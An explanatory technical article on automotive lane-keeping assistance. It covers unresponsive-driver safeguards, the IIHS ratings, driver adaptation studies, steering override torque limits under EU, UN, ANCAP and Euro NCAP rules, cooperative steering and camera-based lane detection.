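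A loud signal when the system shuts off helps a driver who was merely careless, but it is unlikely to help one who has failed to react to every earlier alert. A silent shut-off is worse, because a driver who is awake may believe that the car is still steering. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports silent shut-offs, though not in response to a sleeping driver. A BMW system and one of Nissan's switched off without an alert when testers disabled a key safety feature, and Volvo's did so when the driver unbuckled the seat belt.

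A controlled stop in the lane keeps the car on the road and reduces the energy of any crash, but another vehicle can hit it from behind. From 100 km/h, a car braking at 2 metres per second squared stops in 14 seconds and 193 metres. A driver following two seconds behind, who reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard, stops about 14 metres behind it. A driver only one second behind would have to brake harder to avoid hitting it. Drivers who arrive after the car has stopped have to notice it, possibly at night, in a lane where they expect traffic to be moving.

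Moving to the hard shoulder before stopping would avoid much of this danger, but the car needs sensors that cover the next lane and the traffic behind. On motorways, Regulation 171 requires the ability to make this move only from cars that can also propose or begin lane changes in normal driving. Under Regulation 157, a car may drive itself above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the minimum risk manoeuvre. It should normally wait three seconds after starting the manoeuvre before it begins the lane change.

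The case for stopping rests on the mechanics, not on a measured comparison of how many people each method would save. It is strongest in bends and on roads with oncoming traffic, where an unsteered car is most dangerous. The advantage is smaller on a straight, busy motorway without a hard shoulder, though it's hard to see how an unsteered car would be safer there.

The rules also try to prevent steering assistance from stopping for other reasons. If part of the system fails, Regulation 171 requires the system to reduce its assistance gradually when this is safe. Under IIHS's procedure, a car may lock an inattentive driver out of the system for the rest of the drive, but it must keep steering and controlling its speed until the driver has taken over. A 2026 draft amendment would require the system to stop assisting when it reaches the limits of its abilities, such as when it can no longer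 find the lane, except during an emergency stop for an unresponsive driver (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026)).

### The IIHS safeguard ratings

IIHS published its first ratings of these safeguards in March 2024, covering 14 systems from nine makes. It rated one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor.

Each system can receive demerits in seven categories. A total of up to 9 earns a good overall rating, 10 to 29 acceptable, 30 to 49 marginal, and 50 or more poor. Testers run most tests three times and count the worst result. The table leaves out the category for steering alongside the system, which carries up to 10 demerits.

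| Category | Demerits for a poor result | Systems that met every requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of head, eyes and hands | 30 | 0 of 14 |
| Attention reminders | 30 | 4 of 14 |
| Emergency response | 30 | 1 of 14 |
| Lane changes only with the driver's involvement | 5 | 12 of 14 |
| Restarting after a stop in traffic | 5 | 7 of 14 |
| Seat belt and other safety features in use | 50 | 3 of 14 |

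A poor result for safety features makes the whole rating poor. The two Genesis systems failed every test in that category. By contrast, a system that did nothing in an emergency could still earn a marginal rating if it was good at everything else. This weighting is questionable for the rare driver who has a stroke, but it makes sense if most danger comes from ordinary misuse.

The cars' monitoring systems missed different things. The two Ford systems came close to meeting every requirement and gave an alert immediately when testers covered the camera or the driver's face, but they did not detect that the driver's hands were busy with the foam block. The BMW and the Mercedes-Benz could both detect hands off the wheel, but the BMW did not react to a covered lens or face, and the Mercedes-Benz had no camera facing the driver.

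IIHS wants systems to remind the driver with two kinds of signal, such as a sound and a light, within ten seconds, and to add a third kind or begin slowing the car within 20. Lexus's Teammate system gave its first alerts after four seconds and began to slow the car after 16. Nissan's hands-on system started its reminders after about six seconds but did not give its third signal, a pulse of the brakes, until around 21 seconds, just too late. Seven systems did not combine two kinds of signal within the first 15 seconds.

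For a complete emergency response, the car must begin to slow down within 35 seconds, send a call for help, and prevent the driver from using the system again during that drive. It may stop completely or slow to 10 mph (16 km/h) or less. Only General Motors' system did all three. Five systems did two, five did one, and three did none. One of those three was the other system on the Lexus LS, whose Teammate system had earned the best overall rating, so buyers can't tell from the model name alone what their car will do if they pass out.

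IIHS tested on straight, clearly marked roads in dry daylight. These conditions suit a test of driver monitoring better than one of lane detection, though darkness could make it harder for a camera to see the driver's eyes. The ratings also apply to particular software versions. The Tesla systems, for example, ran a version that preceded a recall in December 2023. IIHS expected quick improvements because, in each category, at least one system did well, so carmakers already knew how to meet each requirement, in some cases with only a software update.

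### How drivers adapt over a month

Tests with a foam block measure what the car does, but not whether its reminders make drivers pay attention. IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab studied this by lending people cars for about a month and filming them.

IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reported on ten drivers of a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control. IIHS later found errors in how researchers had classified the video, recoded the Volvo footage and left out a second group who had driven another model. In the corrected results, drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. With ten people these ratios are very uncertain, and the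 increase in hands-off driving may look so large partly because it was rare in the first days.

A related study, published in 2024, followed 29 people who each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. All of them drove with a version of Pilot Assist that required hands on the wheel. The data came from three years in which the cars received two software updates, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups:

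- The first group drove before either update.
- The second had improved lane centring.
- The third had improved lane centring and improved attention reminders.

All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist than without it on motorways. The first two groups did so more in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group's behaviour hardly changed, but it was distracted for more than 30 per cent of the time with the system on throughout the month. The researchers had also changed how they recruited people and chose only frequent motorway drivers for the third group, so this does not show that better reminders failed. Some drivers may also have switched Pilot Assist on because they wanted to do something else, in which case the difference between assisted and unassisted driving would overstate how much the system distracts people.

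The Tesla study looks more closely at how people learn what a sensor will accept as a response. Its 14 drivers, who had never used such a system, covered a little more than 12,000 miles with it on and got a warning about every 3 miles (5 kilometres). The car first showed an icon, a flashing blue light and a message telling the driver to turn the wheel slightly. A small steering movement, a tap on the indicator stalk or a turn of a dial on the wheel ended the reminder. If the driver did none of these in time, the alerts became stronger until the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip.

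Drivers usually responded within about three seconds. Only 72 warnings went beyond the first reminder, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. In this small sample, one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. A car needs a safe stop for medical emergencies, but a lockout probably matters more for a driver who repeatedly fails to respond.

Between the first week and the fourth, first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 per cent while escalations fell by 64 per cent, so the chance that a given reminder would escalate fell by about 71 per cent. By the car's own records, drivers had become much more responsive, but the video showed them looking away, doing other things and taking both hands off the wheel more often as the weeks went by, both during the alerts and in the ten seconds before and after them. Over the same weeks, they also let go again sooner after an alert ended.

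IIHS concludes that escalating alerts are very effective at changing drivers' behaviour, but that drivers are not necessarily more attentive as a result. The drivers learned to give the steering wheel the occasional nudge that the torque sensor required. A gaze camera would at least require them to look up, although they might learn to time their glances in the same way. Other research links longer lapses of attention to a higher risk of crashing, so shorter lapses could be an improvement. But if the lapses become too frequent, the driver may not have enough time between them to take in what is happening on the road. The researchers consider the overall effect on safety hard to measure.

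## How a driver overrides the steering

A driver should always be able to override lane assistance by turning the wheel. The 2018 text of UN Regulation 79 makes this a condition of approval, requiring that the driver can override a steering function at any moment by deliberate action, for instance to avoid something in the road. How easy this is depends on how much torque the motor adds and how the software responds when the driver resists.

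### The torque balance

While lane assistance is steering, the driver's hands apply one torque to the steering wheel and the motor applies another. The steering resists both, because rolling tyres tend to pull the front wheels straight. When the steering wheel is still or turning slowly, the torques balance:

$$T_{driver} + T_{motor} = k\,\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the steering-wheel angle in degrees and $k$ is the resistance per degree. The formula works for the small angles that lane keeping needs. Normal power steering reduces $k$, so $T_{motor}$ covers only the extra torque from lane assistance. The examples below use a $k$ of 0.4 newton-metres per degree at 72 km/h, a plausible value for a family car.

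Suppose the car drifts right and the system commands 3 degrees of left steering, as in the earlier correction. With nobody holding the wheel, the motor needs 1.2 newton-metres of torque to do this. A driver who means to go right must first cancel this torque. The table shows how hard the driver must push to the right.

| Where the driver wants the wheel | No correction | Motor adds 1.2 N·m | Motor adds 3 N·m |
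|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0 N·m | 1.2 N·m | 3.0 N·m |
| 3 degrees to the right | 1.2 N·m | 2.4 N·m | 4.2 N·m |

Even the gentle correction doubles the effort needed to steer 3 degrees to the right. The largest torque, 4.2 newton-metres, corresponds to a force of 22 newtons at the rim of a steering wheel with a radius of 0.19 metres.

The motor's torque can also change while the driver is resisting it. If the software is steering to a target angle and the wheel does not reach it, the software increases the torque, so a driver holding the wheel in place feels the push grow. A power-steering motor can turn the front wheels of a parked car, so without a torque limit it could overpower most people.

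### Overpowering the motor or making it yield

Designers can cap the motor's torque at a level that a driver can overcome. The driver then overrides the correction by pushing harder than the cap plus the normal resistance of the steering. The software does not have to infer what the driver wants, but the driver feels the full push until the correction ends.

Alternatively, a sensor in the steering column can measure the driver's torque. When the driver steers against the correction and this torque passes a threshold, the software reduces the motor's torque or stops the motor, so the driver has to push hard only for a moment. A car can use both methods, with a threshold below the cap on motor torque for normal use and the cap as a safeguard in case the detection fails.

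The override threshold can't be too close to zero, because bumps in the road and the weight of the driver's hands also twist the sensor. The traded-control mode in the study by George and colleagues gave way to the driver at 0.2 newton-metres, but that was in a simulator, where potholes don't twist the sensor.

Software therefore filters the sensor's signal so that it responds to a steady push and largely ignores a brief spike. A simple filter approaches the driver's torque $T$ gradually:

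$$T_{filtered} = T\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how slowly the filter responds. With a $\tau$ of 0.1 seconds and a threshold of 2 newton-metres, a pothole that jolts the sensor with 6 newton-metres for 0.02 seconds raises the filtered value to only 1.1, so the correction continues. The less torque a driver applies, the longer the override takes. A driver who applies 2.2 newton-metres passes the threshold after 0.24 seconds, one who applies 3 after 0.11 seconds, and one who applies 8 after 0.03 seconds.

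If the motor resumed steering as soon as the driver's torque fell below the override threshold, it could switch on and off several times a second. Designers can prevent this with a lower threshold for resuming, such as 1 newton-metre, and a short delay.

### Why the motor should fade out

The motor's torque should fall gradually when a driver overrides it. Suppose a driver is pushing with 4.2 newton-metres to hold the wheel 3 degrees to the right against a motor torque of 3 newton-metres. If the motor's torque suddenly vanishes, the same push can turn the wheel to 10.5 degrees. At 72 km/h, that increases the sideways acceleration from about 0.5 to 1.8 metres per second squared, and the car swerves further than the driver intended.

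If the torque falls evenly over one second instead, the wheel has reached only about 5 degrees after 0.3 seconds, by which time the driver has probably begun to relax. The drawback of a slow fade is that the motor is still pushing against the driver during that second.

Some carmakers make the steering wheel's resistance high at first and then reduce it rapidly as the driver keeps turning, according to Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues in the IIHS-funded study *Design intent gets lost in translation* (2024). They consider this especially helpful for a driver whose hands were off the wheel.

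### The legal limits

The European Commission's rules limit the force needed to override corrective steering to 50 newtons at the steering wheel rim. They also forbid any sudden loss of significant steering support once the driver has overridden the system. The rules do not define "suddenly" or "significant" numerically, so testers have to judge whether a loss of support meets those terms.

The limit is a force, so the torque it allows depends on the radius of the steering wheel. It allows 8.75 newton-metres at 0.175 metres, 9.5 at 0.19 and 10 at 0.2. These are large values for a car at speed. Unaided drivers in the Delft simulator experiment used an average of 0.64 newton-metres, about a fifteenth of the limit. If the example car needs 1.2 newton-metres for 3 degrees of steering, its motor could resist the driver with as much as 8.3 newton-metres and still comply.

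UN Regulation 79 sets the same limit for corrective steering and for emergency steering functions, which steer to avoid a collision. Law Insider's *Overriding*, a page on a website that collects standard clauses, reproduces regulatory wording that includes the limit for lane centring. That wording also lets the system stay on while the driver steers, provided the driver has priority. Carmakers can therefore choose whether lane centring switches off or stays on when the driver steers.

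Corrections made by braking single wheels need a different limit, because they put little torque on the steering wheel. The driver has to turn the wheel far enough to cancel the turning effect of the brakes, and European law requires that this take no more than 25 degrees. On a car with typical tyres, cancelling the 1,000 newtons of one-sided braking in the earlier example would take about 5 degrees. The limit therefore allows roughly five times as much braking, which would slow a 1,500-kilogram car hard, at over 3 metres per second squared, even if the driver kept it on course.

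### How 50 newtons became the limit

The UN working group on automated steering first drafted a vaguer requirement, which called for systems to suppress "excessive" steering intervention so that the driver could still steer, but did not define "excessive". OICA, the carmakers' international association, objected in its *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016) and proposed objective thresholds instead. A numerical threshold gives carmakers a specific limit to design for and lets two laboratories reach the same verdict on the same car.

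A United Nations list of working papers includes a Korean paper from June 2017 on the effort needed to override emergency steering and automatic lane changes, and an OICA paper from November 2017 on the maximum override force. In an August 2017 bench study by OICA and CLEPA, which represents car-parts suppliers, all the participants agreed that they could easily handle 50 newtons. OICA concluded that this force was suitable for corrective, continuous and emergency steering.

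The study is fairly weak support for the limit. It seems to have tested a figure already under discussion instead of looking for the best one, and the organisations that ran it represent the companies that have to meet the limit. Someone at a test bench expects the force and has nothing else to do, whereas a driver may meet it without warning while avoiding a cyclist. The result also depends on how strong the participants were. The study supports 50 newtons as an upper limit for a healthy adult, but does not show that drivers would find it acceptable.

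### Testing the legal limits

In the European approval test, the car travels on a road with solid lines on both sides and drifts until the system corrects it. The driver then steers against the correction while instruments record the steering force and angle. The car passes if the force stays at or below 50 newtons, the steering support does not suddenly disappear and, for a system that uses the brakes, the driver needs no more than 25 degrees of steering.

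The rules allow this test to be run at any speed and drift rate within the system's range. The carmaker must provide documents showing that the car complies in the rest of that range, but the clause requiring this refers to the paragraph on warning signals instead of the one on override, which looks like a drafting error.

Law Insider's *Overriding force test Sample Clauses* describes a test for lane centring in which the car first steers itself round a curve that requires 80 to 90 per cent of its declared maximum sideways acceleration. The driver then steers the car out of its lane, and the force needed on the wheel must stay below 50 newtons. This is harder to achieve in a bend than on a straight road because the steering motor is already working near the top of its range, so the driver meets more resistance.

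### What drivers have to overcome in practice

Carmakers rarely publish how much steering torque a driver needs to override their systems, so the best evidence comes from consumer tests. ANCAP, which rates new cars in Australia and New Zealand, began looking into the subject after drivers complained that their cars took over the steering or put them in danger. Many said they had switched the system off. One complaint was that the car would resist a swerve and "actively try to drive you into obstacles".

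In *Quantifying User Experience of Lane Support Systems*, Deylen, Terrell and colleagues analysed 655 tests of 28 vehicles, conducted for ANCAP and Euro NCAP between 2019 and 2024. Override torque was measured with a steering robot that kept the car on a path across the line while the system tried to steer it back. Some vehicles that had attracted complaints exceeded ANCAP's limit of 3.5 newton-metres. The researchers consider high override torque a good marker of poor acceptance, because a fully attentive driver may feel forced to fight the car.

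ANCAP set its limit after comparing European cars. It chose a value that drivers could easily override and that carmakers could commonly achieve, so the limit partly reflects what the industry could already do. The requirement, which ANCAP added to its test procedure in April 2024, applies to cars that cannot recognise whether the driver means to leave the lane (ANCAP, 2024).

Easy override also matters when the system is wrong, because the driver can do little except steer against it. One car in the study repeatedly made a second correction during a single test because it reacted to the construction seams in the tarmac.

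Euro NCAP has a similar limit for corrective steering, the 3 newton-metres plus 0.5 described earlier. Testers measure it at 70 km/h on both sides of the car, at five drift rates from 0.2 to 0.6 metres per second. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Protocol* (2026) adds a test for lane centring, in which the car shifts sideways within its lane without indicating, as if to avoid a pothole. The steering wheel turns one way and then the other over four seconds, until the tyres are about 0.15 metres from the marking. For a car 1.85 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane, this shift is about 0.7 metres and needs only about 1.5 degrees of steering at the test speed of 72 km/h. Testers then repeat the manoeuvre with more steering, taking the tyres half a metre over the marking.

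Testers compare the peak torque the driver needs with lane centring on and off. A car earns all five points if the driver needs no more than 2.5 newton-metres with the system on, or if the system increases the torque by no more than a third. Above both limits, the score falls as the increase grows and reaches zero when the torque has more than doubled. For cars with light steering, the score drops sharply just above 2.5 newton-metres. For example, a car that needs 1.2 newton-metres with the system off gets five points if it needs 2.5 with the system on, but none if it needs 2.6.

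| Where the figure comes from | Torque | Force at a radius of 0.19 m |
|---|---|---|
| George and colleagues' simulator, traded control | 0.2 N·m | 1 N |
| Euro NCAP, lane centring, full points for torque | 2.5 N·m | 13 N |
| Euro NCAP, corrective steering | 3.0 N·m, plus 0.5 | 16 N, or 18 N with the tolerance |
| ANCAP, corrective steering | 3.5 N·m | 18 N |
| Euro NCAP, lane centring, limit for points on its response | 5.0 N·m | 26 N |
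| EU and UN law | 9.5 N·m | 50 N |

Consumer safety-rating organisations limit the effort needed to override corrective steering to little more than a third of what the law allows, so a car can be legal to sell and still be far harder to override than they think drivers will accept. WhichCar's *Euro NCAP upset carmakers did bare minimum lane keep assist* quotes the head of Euro NCAP as saying that it had reduced its torque requirements. He also thought that making these systems helpful was the manufacturers' job, not Euro NCAP's.

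### Too light or too heavy

An override that needs very little force would suit drivers who mean to steer, but it would also let a sleeping driver cancel the correction by accident. If the sleeping driver's hand hangs from the right side of the rim and pulls down with 10 newtons, for example, it turns the wheel to the right with a torque of 1.9 newton-metres.

A car that gives way at 1.5 newton-metres would treat the hand's pull of 1.9 newton-metres to the right as deliberate and stop correcting. If the car kept correcting but its motor was capped at 1.2 newton-metres, the hand would still turn the wheel almost 2 degrees to the right. To turn the wheel the intended 3 degrees to the left, the motor would need 3.1 newton-metres, made up of 1.2 for the steering and 1.9 to cancel the hand. An alert driver who held the wheel straight would then feel 3.1 newton-metres, which is within the 3.5 that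 ANCAP accepts.

In this example, a system can therefore keep steering despite a limp hand on the wheel and still be fairly easy to override. It can't do so when the driver slumps over the wheel, because a pull of 30 newtons produces 5.7 newton-metres, and a motor strong enough to overcome that torque would fail both consumer tests.

Torque alone shows how hard the driver is pushing but not why. The indicator, the driver-monitoring camera and the pattern of steering can help identify the reason. A limp hand pulls steadily on the wheel, while a driver who is steering turns it and then turns it back.

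### Hard cases

A driver passing a cyclist without indicating might move out by a metre over three seconds and cross a solid centre line. The average sideways speed is 0.33 metres per second, well within the range in which European law requires a correction. The carmaker can't treat every movement at that speed as intended, because many dangerous drifts are just as slow. If the driver is steering 3 degrees to the left with 1.2 newton-metres of torque and the correction adds 1.2 to the right, the wheel returns to straight ahead and the car stops turning. It keeps moving out, but only at the sideways speed it has already reached, which may be slower than the driver wanted. To keep turning, the driver has to notice this and push twice as hard. Most people could do so easily, but some will be startled and others will pass closer to the cyclist than they intended.

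The best approach is probably for the car to recognise when the driver is attentive, as in the Euro NCAP rules that link corrections to driver monitoring. If the car weakens a correction because the driver is attentive, it must restore full strength soon enough to protect a driver who looks away from the road for up to four seconds. According to carsales, ANCAP wants cars either to have an override torque low enough for the driver to steer with the system or to distinguish intentional lane departures from unintentional ones.

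In an emergency swerve, the driver pulls hard on the wheel, so the software detects the override almost at once. How the motor releases the wheel is a more serious problem. A sudden release adds to an already violent movement, while a slow fade opposes it. A designer could make the motor's torque fade faster when the driver turns the wheel faster. The system should also not steer the car back while the driver is still passing the obstacle. In Griffiths and Gillespie's experiment, guidance that did not detect objects in the lane made drivers hit more of them.

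Requiring a high torque to override the steering protects a driver who is asleep, but that driver may wake with a start and grab the wheel. If the car has been heading back into its lane, a sudden pull could send it out again, and the software cannot tell from the torque whether the driver has looked at the road. European law still gives the driver priority. This seems right, since a driver who wakes up may also be the first to see a stationary lorry. Euro NCAP allows a higher override torque while the car classes the driver as distracted, but the driver must still be able to override the steering.

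A driver with arthritis or only one usable arm may struggle to push with 50 newtons for several seconds. In one of the 1970 experiments in *Braking and Steering Effort Capabilities of Drivers*, women changed lanes while the steering unexpectedly became much heavier, similar to the effect of an assistance system resisting the driver. The researchers measured power, which is torque multiplied by the wheel's turning speed. The weakest 5 per cent of the women produced no more than 0.023 horsepower (17 watts).

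At that power, a driver could turn the wheel at about 100 degrees per second against a torque of 9.5 newton-metres, and at about 280 degrees per second against 3.5 newton-metres. The first speed is enough for a lane change but slow for an emergency swerve. The calculation is rough because people do not produce the same power at every torque, but it suggests that the legal limit leaves the weakest drivers little margin when they need to act quickly.

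A 2015 European directive was meant to let authorities match a car's controls to the force that a disabled driver can apply. For *On the Assessment of Fitness to Drive*, Dols, Girbes-Juan and Jimenez ran 200 trials to establish the steering and braking forces that current cars require. Examiners who judge a driver's strength by the forces of normal steering may overlook the extra force needed to resist a correction. A driver with limited strength would benefit from trying to override the system before buying the car.

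### Switching off or staying on

A corrective system has little left to do once the driver has overridden it, but lane centring could continue for hours. Designers of lane centring must decide how it responds when the driver moves towards one side of the lane, for example to leave more room beside a lorry. Some systems allow cooperative steering, in which lane centring stays on while the driver steers within the lane, and others switch off.

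IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) compares four systems, which IIHS tested by moving the car gently from one side of the lane to the other.

| System | While the driver steers within the lane | How support returns |
|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise | Stays on | It never stopped |
| Nissan and Infiniti ProPILOT Assist | Stays on | It never stopped |
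| General Motors Super Cruise | Stops | By itself, sometimes after a delay, once the driver has returned to the middle and stopped steering |
| Tesla Autopilot | Stops | The driver has to switch it on again |

These results date from November 2024, and carmakers can change this behaviour with a software update. Autocar Professional's *Euro NCAP’s New Assisted Driving Grading to reduce safety tech confusion* describes an earlier trial of Euro NCAP's pothole test. The testers steered the BMW round a cone easily, and its steering assistance also resumed by itself when they returned to the lane. They needed real effort to steer the Tesla away from its set steering angle.

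The argument for switching off is that it avoids mode confusion, in which the driver is mistaken about whether the system is on. If every steering movement ends the assistance, the rule is simple, but it only helps drivers who know it. If a driver steers slightly away from a lorry and then lets go of the wheel, believing the system is still on, nothing is steering the car. In a bend, it could reach the lane marking in little more than a second, as calculated earlier.

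Cooperative steering avoids that gap and lets the driver feel small corrections through the wheel. Mueller and colleagues cite research in which drivers responded sooner, and with smaller movements, when their hands were already on the wheel. The risk is that the system may stay on and keep pushing against the driver. Some systems resist so strongly that drivers complain of fighting them, and Mueller and colleagues regard these as obviously noncooperative.

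Euro NCAP now rewards cars that stay on without fighting the driver. A car earns 20 points for its response, four times as many as for low torque alone, if the driver needs less than 5 newton-metres and the system meets these conditions:

- Lane centring keeps steering throughout the pothole manoeuvre.
- If it pauses when the car goes partly over the marking, it resumes by itself once the car is back in its lane.
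- It stops during a full lane change and resumes by itself in the new lane.

A system that switches off when the driver steers round a pothole gets none of the 20 points. This gives carmakers that sell in Europe a good reason to adopt cooperative steering, though the rating does not require it.

### What 1,260 owners believed and intended

Mueller and colleagues surveyed 1,260 American owners of Ford, General Motors, Nissan or Infiniti, and Tesla vehicles between August 2023 and March 2024, with slightly more than 300 for each make. All of them drove at least once a week and used lane centring together with adaptive cruise control at least sometimes. To exclude people who did not know their system, the researchers asked applicants to find three pieces of information in a picture of the dashboard, and 1,491 failed.

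The owners first watched a video of a driver moving from one side of the lane to the other. Most owners of every make thought their own system would stay on, and only a small minority in each group thought it would switch off completely. The Tesla and General Motors systems would have switched off, so most of their owners, though experienced, had not learned how their cars responded to a basic steering movement. Drivers who expect a system to stay on will be less surprised by one that does, which is a good argument for cooperative steering.

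Many owners were also wrong about hands-free driving. About 45 per cent of Tesla owners and 38 per cent of Nissan owners thought their cars let them drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer, although both systems required hands on the wheel. Another 59 per cent of General Motors owners and 46 per cent of Ford owners did not realise their cars were designed for extended hands-free driving on some roads.

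The researchers then showed owners three motorway scenes, filmed from a car of their own make with the system on. In one, the road was clear. In another, the car overtook a pickup and trailer that were touching the lane line. In the last, the pickup and trailer swerved in and out of their lane before the car passed them. The owners said whether they would steer to one side and how many hands they would have on the wheel.

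| Scene | Cooperative-system owners who would steer to one side, compared with the others | Cooperative-system owners who would keep both hands off, compared with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 36% more likely (3 to 77%) | No clear difference |
| Trailer on the lane line | 26% more likely (8 to 45%) | 40% less likely (9 to 61%) |
| Swerving trailer | 29% more likely (12 to 46%) | 48% less likely (22 to 67%) |

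The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals, and they are wide. The differences of 40 and 48 per cent are relative, and amount to four or five people in every hundred, because few people in any group wanted to drive past the trailer hands-free. When the trailer was on the lane line, about 9 per cent of Tesla and General Motors owners wanted to, against 5 or 6 per cent of Ford and Nissan owners. When it swerved, the figures were about 10 and 5 per cent.

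Much of that gap comes from Nissan owners, of whom only 3 or 4 per cent would have kept both hands off. Ford's figure of 7 per cent was close to Tesla's 8 or 9. Each group had only two makes, so it is hard to separate the effect of cooperative steering from other differences between the cars and their buyers. For example, some people may have bought a Nissan because they like to steer.

The researchers adjusted the results for what owners would do without the system, or for how often they usually drove hands-free. These adjustments help but cannot remove every difference between the groups. They may also hide part of the effect if a cooperative system is why some owners generally keep their hands on the wheel.

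A design can influence drivers who misunderstand it, and the researchers suggest that this influence is implicit. Drivers whose system switches off every time they steer may become reluctant to steer because switching it on again is a nuisance, without working out the rule. This is plausible, but the survey did not test it. In any case, only 13 to 18 per cent of each group preferred to be involved in the steering, and most preferred to leave it to the system.

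People who watch a video at home may also overestimate how careful they would be on the road. Depending on the scene, 61 to 82 per cent of each group said they would have two hands on the wheel. But the Tesla drivers in the earlier IIHS study took both hands off more often as the weeks went by, though they knew a camera was recording them. The survey is good evidence of what owners believe about their cars, but much weaker evidence of how they steer.

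The researchers also could not examine how hard each system resisted the driver. A system that stays on but resists with 4 newton-metres of torque may discourage steering as much as one that switches off, and the survey would have counted it as cooperative.

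## How a camera finds the lane

Lane-departure warning, corrective steering and lane centring all rely on the lane model, so an error in it affects all three. The software has to turn the camera's flat pictures into distances on the road. Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, analyses 20 pictures a second, according to Sato and Chen's *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (2022), so a car travelling at 72 km/h moves one metre between pictures.

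### One picture, step by step

A typical system handles each picture like this, though some designs merge several steps:

1. The software finds the pixels that show lane markings.
2. It groups them into separate lines, so that the left marking does not mix with the right one or with those of the next lane.
3. It projects each line onto the road surface, which gives every point a distance ahead and a distance to the side.
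4. It fits a smooth curve through the points of each line.
5. It combines the result with those from earlier pictures.
6. It passes on the car's position and heading, the curvature of the road and a confidence value for each line.

The curve in step 4 is often a short polynomial. At a distance $z$ ahead, the marking lies to the side of the car by

$$y(z) = y_0 + \theta z + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa z^2$$

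where $y_0$ is its sideways distance level with the car, $\theta$ the angle between car and marking in radians, and $\kappa$ the curvature. If the fit gives a $y_0$ of 1.65 metres and the car is 1.85 metres wide, the distance to lane marking is 1.65 − 0.925 = 0.725 metres.

A bend with a radius of 800 metres shifts the marking sideways by only 0.06 metres at a distance of 10 metres, but by 0.56 metres at 30. The software therefore has to use markings well ahead of the car to measure a bend.

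In step 5, the software predicts where the markings should now be from the car's speed and rate of turn, then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new measurement. If it moves a fifth of the way each time, one picture that puts a marking 0.5 metres out shifts the estimate by only 0.1 metres. If the software keeps mistaking a tar seam 0.5 metres away for the marking, the estimate is 0.45 metres out after ten pictures, or half a second.

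The distances to the left and right markings should add up to the lane width, which gives a simple check on the outputs. In *OpenLKA*, Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues (2025) plotted Openpilot's two distances over a drive and found that their sum stayed nearly constant, around the nominal 3.35 metres. This is a good sign, but the check cannot reveal an error that shifts both markings equally in the same direction.

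### From edges to learned networks

Early software followed hand-written rules. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *GFSR*, describe the usual sequence as cleaning up the picture, extracting features, filtering, detecting edges and fitting lines. A lane marking is a bright band on a darker road, so the software looked for edge pixels, where the brightness changed sharply. It then fitted lines to these pixels, often with the Hough transform, which counts how many edge pixels lie on each possible straight line and keeps the lines with the highest counts.

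It is difficult to decide how large a jump in brightness should count as an edge. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 255, a marking has a brightness of 200 and the road 80 in sunshine, while in shade the marking has a brightness of 50 and the road 20. A threshold of 60 detects the marking in sunshine but misses it in shade, while a threshold of 20 detects it in both but also picks up tar seams, kerbs and the edge of the shadow.

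Neural networks, which learn from examples, replaced these rules. People mark the lane lines in thousands of pictures, and training adjusts the network until its output matches their markings. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the networks into five families.

| Family | What the network outputs | Main drawback |
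|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | A label for every pixel | Heavy computing, and a separate step to group the pixels |
| Row by row | The most likely position of each line in each row of the picture | Trouble with sharply curved or nearly horizontal lines |
| Anchors | Corrections to a set of preset lines | Presets that may not suit an unfamiliar road |
| Key points | Separate points, which the software then joins | Missing points break up the line |
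| Curves | The coefficients of a curve | A small error in one coefficient can bend the whole line |

Processing speed matters because the car has little computing power to spare. Sato and Chen cite a row-by-row network that processed more than 300 images a second and a segmentation network of similar accuracy that processed 75. Openpilot represented lane lines as curves, which let it run on a device much like a smartphone.

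A neural network can use the whole scene to estimate where a marking runs behind a lorry or across a worn patch, but it can also detect a line where there is none.

In the anchor networks that Wang, Ding and colleagues examined, the confidence value mainly indicated whether a line was present, because the training had rewarded nothing else. Its correlation with how closely the detected line matched the true position was only 0.40, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. They added a second output that estimates the quality of the position, and the combined score had a correlation of 0.69. A car that uses confidence alone to determine whether to steer may therefore respond to a real line whose position has been estimated wrongly.

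### How a small error grows with distance

Take a camera 1.3 metres above a flat road, looking straight ahead. Its focal length $f$ is 1,000 pixels, so an object one metre wide covers 100 pixels at a distance of 10 metres. If a point on the road appears $v$ pixels below the horizon and $u$ pixels to the side, its distance ahead $Z$ and sideways position $X$ are

$$Z = \frac{f h}{v} \qquad X = \frac{h u}{v}$$

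where $h$ is the height of the camera. A marking 1.75 metres to the right and 30 metres ahead appears 43.3 pixels below the horizon and 58.3 pixels to the side.

When the driver brakes and the nose of the car dips by half a degree, everything in the picture moves up by 8.7 pixels. The point is then only 34.6 pixels below the horizon position the software uses, so the software calculates that it is 37.6 metres ahead instead of 30, and 2.19 metres to the side instead of 1.75.

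| Distance ahead | Marking's depth below the horizon | Sideways error from one pixel to the side | Sideways error from a dip of 0.5 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 130 pixels | 0.01 m | 0.13 m |
| 30 m | 43 pixels | 0.03 m | 0.44 m |
| 60 m | 22 pixels | 0.06 m | 1.18 m |

The dip moves both markings outwards. If the car is in the middle of the lane, the two errors cancel and the calculated lane centre doesn't change. If the software has only one marking, the error remains and the car seems to point about 0.7 degrees away from that marking, slightly more than the 0.6 degrees of the drifting car in the earlier example.

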